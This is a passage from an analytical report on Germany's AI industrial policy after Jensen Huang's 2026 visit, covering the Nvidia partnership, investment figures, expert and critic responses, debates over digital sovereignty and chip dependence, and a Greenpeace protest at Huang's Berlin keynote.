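| Nearly $10 billion | Nvidia's commitment across Europe | Includes the four stakes |
| More than €850 billion | Investment in Germany by Made for Germany's members, 2025 to 2028 | More than €200 billion invested in 2025, the rest planned |
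| €2.9 trillion to €4.1 trillion | Possible investment and financing in Germany by 2035 | An estimate that binds nobody |

The last figure covers energy, infrastructure and defence as well as AI and industry, so it is a poor measure of AI investment alone. When the group started in July 2025, 61 companies announced €631 billion in plans. It now has 147 members, and part of the increase in planned investment comes from counting the plans of companies that had not yet joined. Huang's billion is less than half a percent of what the members say they invested in 2025, so Nvidia can be one of Germany's largest venture investors while accounting for a very small share of investment in the German economy.

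### Which shortages the agreement addresses

The declaration addresses the weakness in software that Huang described in Berlin. If the project delivers good industrial models, a machine builder could adapt one instead of hiring a research team. The government is prioritising industrial AI and leaving general frontier models to others, in line with what economy minister Katherina Reiche said in August. "We probably won't win the race when it comes to large language models," she said in *Reiche sees industrial AI as offering competitive advantage* (2026), an article on deutschland.de.

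The planned stakes address the shortage of venture capital for only four companies. They don't make German pension funds or insurers invest more in start-ups, which would help the hundreds of founders Nvidia doesn't choose. A start-up that grows with Nvidia's money also gains a shareholder with an interest in which chips it buys.

Germany is furthest behind on compute, and the government has not made public any new promise about it in the declaration. The agreement is about models, so it also cannot supply the energy that Huang called for in Davos or shorten the wait for a grid connection in Frankfurt.

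Skills get less attention than in June 2025, when the partners promised training courses. An open model helps a company without AI know-how only if someone on the staff can install it, connect it to the machines and notice when it is wrong. The Plattform Industrie 4.0 could organise help with this, but it would need money and people, and the project lacks a budget.

### A yearly review

When Merz proposed his yearly review with Huang, he also hoped that Huang would be "extremely happy" with Germany as a place to invest, according to EconoTimes, which cites Nvidia's account of the conversation. A yearly review can be useful because ministries tend to finish things before the chancellor has to report on them. But Huang is an odd choice of reviewer because his company supplies the chips. He would notice if Germany had bought more of them, but he would have little reason to ask whether it had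 become too dependent on them.

At the time of the signing, the government said its next step was to bring researchers, industry and smaller companies into the work through the Plattform Industrie 4.0. Under Merz's proposal, a first review would be due by October 2027. By then the two men could at least check whether the project has a budget and has published a model that a Mittelstand company can download. They could also check whether more of the companies in Bitkom's survey have started using AI in production.

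## How German officials, industry and commentators responded

Friedrich Merz did not dispute Huang's criticism when they met on stage. He thanked Huang for investing in Germany and said that Huang's words gave him confidence in the country's business model, according to Guancha's translation. He said he had always insisted that Germany must not give up manufacturing, and that the country could now combine its manufacturing experience with AI. He also said he agreed with Huang that America had made a serious mistake by moving its factories abroad, though Huang had described the move without calling it a mistake.

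The moderator asked Merz for concrete examples of what his government was doing to bring AI to smaller companies. Merz replied that Ola Källenius of Mercedes-Benz had just shown him a model of the new S-Class and promised that it would drive itself in Germany by the end of the year. Stanciuc reports that Merz then asked the Mittelstand to open its data to AI and said he was "fully committed" to making Germany one of the world's most advanced places for using it. Merz named no programme, law or budget, though he later agreed that working with Nvidia was part of the plan.

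His answer left the next step to companies, but the grid connections and permits that delay German data centres depend mainly on public authorities and network operators.

### Answers to the warning itself

Direct responses to Huang's London remark are hard to find, because commentary soon turned to the summit and the agreement with Nvidia. One of the clearest came from Januschewsky (2026), who advises small businesses in Salzburg, Austria, on AI. *Der Kanzler trifft den Lieferanten* mocked the scene in Berlin as one in which the man whose chips power Europe's AI plans tells Europeans to get to work, and the chancellor replies by making an appointment. Like many others, Januschewsky mistakenly believed that Huang had made the remark at the summit.

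He shares Huang's impatience and writes that Europe's standstill has annoyed him for years. But he thinks the problem is that Europe's speed depends on machines others own, not that Europeans lack motivation.

This is a good reply to the advice to get going, because a German company that uses more AI pays more to foreign owners of chips and models. It explains less convincingly why so many companies don't use AI at all. In Bitkom's survey, companies mostly blamed a lack of know-how, which they would still lack if Germans owned the data centres. Huang could also reply that hesitation may be part of the reason Europeans own so few of the machines.

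### What researchers made of the agreement

The Science Media Center Germany, which collects expert comments for journalists, asked five AI researchers about the partnership before the government announced it. Their comments were therefore based on press reports, including a figure in the hundreds of millions of euros that the government has not confirmed. In *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität*, Glauner, Ommer and colleagues (2026) considered the partnership sensible but no substitute for European hardware and software.

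Patrick Glauner, a professor at the Deggendorf Institute of Technology, liked the plan to let companies adapt the models, run them themselves and keep control of their data. He thought that doing without Nvidia was unrealistic for now, and that hundreds of millions of euros was far too little for what Europe needs.

Glauner disagrees with the investor Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, who called compute the big bottleneck. He considers capital, entrepreneurship and better conditions for business more important. They probably have different companies in mind. Zu Fürstenberg's firm backs AI developers, some of which need thousands of chips to train a model. Glauner wants Germany to concentrate on efficient models and on embedded AI, which runs on a chip inside the product. A company developing a small model to detect drill wear can do without a huge data centre, but it still needs investors and a manufacturer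 willing to try the model.

His emphasis on entrepreneurship is close to Huang's diagnosis, but he also wants changes that only politicians can make. He would simplify regulation, bring down energy prices and give insurance companies more freedom to invest in start-ups.

Björn Ommer, of LMU Munich, was more positive about the deal. His research group helped develop the method behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, and former members later founded Black Forest Labs, which Nvidia has invested in. He called the partnership a necessary bridge but warned against treating it as the destination. He argued that a country that shuts itself off from the best chips today also loses the chance to develop its own AI systems and become more independent later. Meanwhile, he said, it should build up other hardware suppliers and its own expertise.

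Ommer also warned that frontier language models cost far more to train and to run safely for years than models for other kinds of data, so Europe should choose carefully where to pursue technological sovereignty. In August, the economy minister, Katherina Reiche, had similarly ranked industrial AI above the race for large language models.

### How Nvidia gains from Huang's advice

The main objection to Huang's advice is that his company profits when Germany follows it. Germany is short of computing power, and whoever fills the gap will probably buy from Nvidia, which leads the market for chips that train AI. In *Was Nvidia so wichtig macht*, an article in the Berlin newspaper taz, Bergt (2026) wrote that today's chatbots would be inconceivable without the company's chips. In its 2025 financial year, Nvidia kept about 75 cents of every dollar of sales after the direct cost of its products,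 an exceptionally high margin.

Nvidia also invests in start-ups that need such chips. Markus Beckedahl, who founded the news site netzpolitik.org and is one of Germany's best-known digital rights campaigners, argued in *Die Bundesregierung gibt digitale Souveränität auf* (2026) that this sounds great but draws the start-ups into Nvidia's ecosystem and strengthens its power. On the American side, Basu (2026) reported in *Nvidia's global power play* that investors were examining a circular flow of money, in which Nvidia helps finance the companies that buy its products.

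Suppose Nvidia invests €20 million in a robotics start-up, which spends €8 million of it on renting chips from a cloud provider. If half the rent pays for Nvidia equipment, €4 million goes back to Nvidia, of which about €3 million is gross profit. For its €20 million, Nvidia has that profit and shares in the start-up. It can't profit merely by paying start-ups to use its chips, so it needs them to succeed or at least remain customers.

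The circular flow makes it harder to judge how strong demand is. If many customers buy with Nvidia's money, its sales would fall when it invests less. Basu notes that shares and bonds of CoreWeave, a cloud company backed by Nvidia, had plunged along with those of similar companies. Such a crisis may hurt a German start-up part-owned by Nvidia through both its investor and the cloud company it rents from.

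Public money also pays for systems built on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia says the supercomputer JUPITER in Jülich, near Cologne, contains about 24,000 of them. The EU, the federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia budgeted €500 million to build and run it, though only part of that went to Nvidia. Another public research machine, Blue Lion near Munich, is due to use the company's newer Vera Rubin chips.

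Critics suspect that the October agreement will add to this. Beckedahl called it a gift to a guest, €300 million for graphics cards in exchange for a conversation on stage. He was more careful in *Merz rollt Amazon und NVIDIA den roten Teppich aus* (2026), an article he wrote with Joris Kanowski the same day for the campaign group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie. They wrote that nobody yet knew what the money was for, and cited a suggestion from the public broadcaster's news programme Tagesschau that it might help German companies rent computing power in Deutsche Telekom's cloud. The cautious version is better because the government has announced no sum and Nvidia would benefit only indirectly from any rent.

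Nvidia was lobbying on German AI policy long before Huang's tour. Lobbyregister des Bundestags' *KI-Strategie und KI-Aktionsplan* (2024), an entry in parliament's public register of lobbyists, covers the German subsidiary's work on the government's AI action plan from May 2024 to November 2025. Nvidia supported the plan's aim of turning Germany's excellent research and skills into measurable economic success. Such lobbying is legal and common. Huang made the same argument much more bluntly in October.

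### Why a seller can still be right

Huang's commercial interest is a good reason to check his claims, but the evidence supports him on compute. Germany's shortage is large even in figures that don't come from Nvidia, and Ommer, who doesn't sell chips, also thinks the country must run powerful computing infrastructure of its own.

Huang's commercial interest is more likely to affect which remedies he emphasises. A chipmaker will notice a shortage of chips sooner than a shortage of technicians who can connect an AI system to an old lathe. When Huang mentions another obstacle, such as energy, removing it usually lets customers install more chips. If the German government followed only his advice, Germany could end up with well-equipped data centres but too few companies able to use them.

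Huang openly acknowledged Nvidia's commercial interest in Germany, telling the summit that he represented a large American company and that its German partnerships were also very good for Nvidia. In Guancha's translation, he added that the work with Mercedes-Benz had led Nvidia to invest in robotics and eventually in Agile Robots. He said he invested because he believed in Germany.

Huang's history with German carmakers is some evidence that both sides can gain. Källenius appeared to think so at the keynote, where he said self-driving technology could cut deaths caused by human error "down to zero", according to ABC News. But he is developing that technology with Nvidia, so he is no more neutral than Huang.

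Nvidia's interests and Germany's are similar as long as German companies use the chips well, but they differ when a company could manage with fewer chips or a cheaper supplier. Beckedahl and Kanowski suspect that Huang meets politicians in public only when there is a deal to announce that benefits Nvidia. Even if they are right, Germany could still get enough in return, but nobody can judge that until the government publishes the budget and the terms.

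### Can AI be sovereign on Nvidia's chips?

The government and Deutsche Telekom say that using American chips in Germany can make the country more independent. In June 2025 Merz called the planned AI factory an "important step" towards digital sovereignty (Kobie, *Nvidia, Deutsche Telekom team up for "sovereign" industrial AI cloud*). Schindera, arguing for Deutsche Telekom in *AI sovereignty for Germany and Europe*, describes the factory as part of a sovereign "Deutschland-Stack" because SAP provides the software platform. German companies can use the factory for work they would otherwise send to an American cloud.

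Beckedahl and Kanowski think the government has largely given up on sovereignty. They recall that France and Germany put it at the top of their agenda in November 2025, to make themselves less open to blackmail by Donald Trump and less dependent on a few companies. They say the reasons have grown stronger since then, citing the dispute over Greenland, a temporary shutdown of Anthropic's models and the throttling of Starlink satellite internet in Ukraine.

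Nine days after the summit, Beckedahl went further in Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Mit mehr Abhängigkeit digital souverän werden?* (2026), comparing the government to a smoker who buys another carton of cigarettes to quit. He was criticising the idea that Germany will be safe if American companies build enough data centres there, because the two countries will then be too closely connected for anything to happen. If an American cloud company stopped serving Germany, both sides would lose something, but the company would lose some of its revenue while its customers might be unable to work that day.

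The examples of Anthropic and Starlink don't fit Nvidia well, because both involve services that the provider can stop at any moment. A chip belongs to its buyer, and Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch. Beckedahl's argument therefore applies more to Amazon, which announced at the summit a €16 billion investment in Germany for 2027, than to Nvidia, whose chief executive got most of the attention. Beckedahl and Kanowski also question how much of Amazon's investment is new, because it matches the company's recent spending trend.

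The degree of control in the Industrial AI Cloud depends on which part one looks at:

| Part | Who supplies it | If the supplier withdrew |
|---|---|---|
| Daily operation | Deutsche Telekom | Another European operator could take over |
| Business software platform | SAP | Customers would need a long time to switch |
| Open models | Various developers, including SOOFI and Nvidia | Downloaded copies would keep working |
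| Chips | Nvidia | Installed chips would keep working, but nobody could add newer ones |
| Software for programming the chips | Nvidia | Installed versions would keep working, without updates |

Losing Nvidia as a supplier would therefore hurt Germany gradually, as its existing chips aged and broke down. Germany would have time to react, but perhaps not enough, because a chip that is excellent today is usually a poor choice for training a large model five years later.

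The US government is a greater threat to the chip supply than Nvidia, which wants to sell. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited exports of advanced chips to most countries, including EU members such as Poland and Austria. Germany was exempt, and the Trump administration dropped the rule in May before companies had to comply. But the rule showed that a US government was willing to limit how much compute its European allies could buy.

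Even the German operator is exposed to American pressure. Deutsche Telekom earned almost two-thirds of its 2024 revenue in the United States, mainly through its mobile phone company there. That gives American authorities a way to hurt the company financially if it refuses to hand over data held in Munich, though it doesn't give them free access to that data.

The least visible dependence on Nvidia is in the software. Hintze lists Nvidia's contributions to the German partnership as its Blackwell chips, engineers, know-how and CUDA, its platform for programming the chips. Programmers have used CUDA since 2007, and much of the specialised software for AI and simulation relies on it. A company that switches to another maker's chips may have to rewrite parts of its programs, retest them and retrain its staff. Switching becomes more expensive as more engineers learn CUDA through a publicly funded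 project.

### What Germany could do about its dependence

Beckedahl and Kanowski want the government to keep competition open, support alternatives to Nvidia, spread supply chains over more companies, build skills, keep control of data and apply existing laws. They write that nobody is demanding that Germany stop installing Nvidia's chips.

Alternatives to Nvidia already exist. The University of Stuttgart's Hunter supercomputer, in operation since 2025, uses chips from Nvidia's rival AMD. Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips, so even frontier models don't require Nvidia. These examples weaken the claim that there is no way around Nvidia, but AMD and Google are also American, so neither example makes Germany less dependent on the United States. A customer that buys from AMD has a better bargaining position with Nvidia but is still exposed to an American export ban.

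European chips would offer that protection, but they are much further behind. The French company SiPearl has designed a general-purpose processor for European supercomputers, including part of JUPITER, but this kind of processor can't replace Nvidia's AI chips. Glauner sees better prospects in embedded chips, for which he says Germany has exciting suppliers. This market suits German manufacturers because a chip that controls a gripper needs to be cheap, reliable and energy-efficient, but doesn't need to train a large language model.

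Europe also has leverage. The most advanced chips, including Nvidia's, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, which needs mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both in south-western Germany. Europe could withhold this equipment in an extreme dispute, but doing so would harm some of its own best companies and cut off the supply of chips it needs, so the threat is useful mainly for discouraging an American ban.

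Models are easier to replace than chips, and SOOFI is already working on alternatives. Germany's AI association, KI-Verband, said in its 2025 press release *Rückenwind für die KI-Entwicklung in Deutschland und Europa* that Europe lacked a language model large enough to be the starting point for specialised ones. Developers could also use such a model's outputs to train smaller models that run on much less hardware, a process called distillation. SOOFI trained its first model on Nvidia chips, but users who download it can also run it on other makers' chips.

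The easiest precaution would be for the ministries to require, in the October agreement, that every model the project publishes also runs on at least one other manufacturer's chips, and that companies can take their data and trained models elsewhere. Engineers would need extra time for this, and the models might run more slowly at first. Because the government may spend hundreds of millions, it can demand terms that a small machine builder could never demand alone.

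Private companies have little reason to wait for alternatives. The translation company DeepL bought a ready-made Nvidia system with 576 of its AI chips, according to heise's *Nvidia wants to anchor itself in the European AI world*. A company competing with Google gains more from starting this year than from an independence that mostly benefits others, so Ommer's bridge could easily become permanent unless the government pays for alternatives.

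### The protest at the keynote

Most of these critics want Germany to build up its AI, but with less dependence on American companies. The activists from Greenpeace's German branch who interrupted Huang's keynote objected to the build-out itself. About 20 minutes into the speech, while Huang was showing Nvidia's newest hardware, they stood on chairs with a banner, according to *Protest over Nvidia chips in Russian drones interrupts Huang* (Stanciuc, 2026). Greenpeace says they also projected the banner's slogan, "clean up your dirty business", onto the stage.

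One protester asked what Huang was doing about Nvidia chips found in Russian drones. Huang replied, "All important issues, but let me get through my keynote," as security staff led the group out.

The question probably referred to an August statement by Ukraine's defence intelligence service, which had found a Jetson Orin module in a Russian S-71 cruise missile. 凤凰网's *英伟达GTC柏林演讲风波* (2026), a summary of Business Insider's report, notes that the Ukrainians did not accuse Nvidia of knowingly supplying Russia. The Jetson Orin is a small computer for robots, cameras and drones, so it is part of the physical AI that Huang recommends to German industry. Simple versions cost a few hundred dollars and many distributors sell them, so it is hard for Nvidia to know where they all end up.

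In its press release, Greenpeace asks for an independent audit of all distributors, subsidiaries and other sellers to ensure that nobody uses Nvidia's products to violate human rights or builds them into military equipment. The release doesn't mention Russia, and taken literally, the demand would also rule out Nvidia's products in the weapons of Ukraine and its allies. An audit could find careless distributors, but it could hardly trace every module resold through several countries.

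In the same release, Greenpeace also calls on Nvidia to extend its target of 100% renewable energy from its own operations to its whole manufacturing supply chain by 2030. Most of that chain is in East Asia, where chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea still rely heavily on fossil fuels. Benjamin Stephan, a campaigner at Greenpeace International, blamed the unchecked expansion of data centres for damage to water and soil and for rising electricity bills. Greenpeace also fears that Nvidia is inflating a bubble that is about to burst by financing more data centres.

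The complaint about electricity is the most relevant to Germany. Glauner lists cheaper power among the things German AI needs, and new data centres can raise prices if they are built before new power plants and grid lines. Greenpeace therefore also asks Nvidia to invest substantially in additional renewable capacity.
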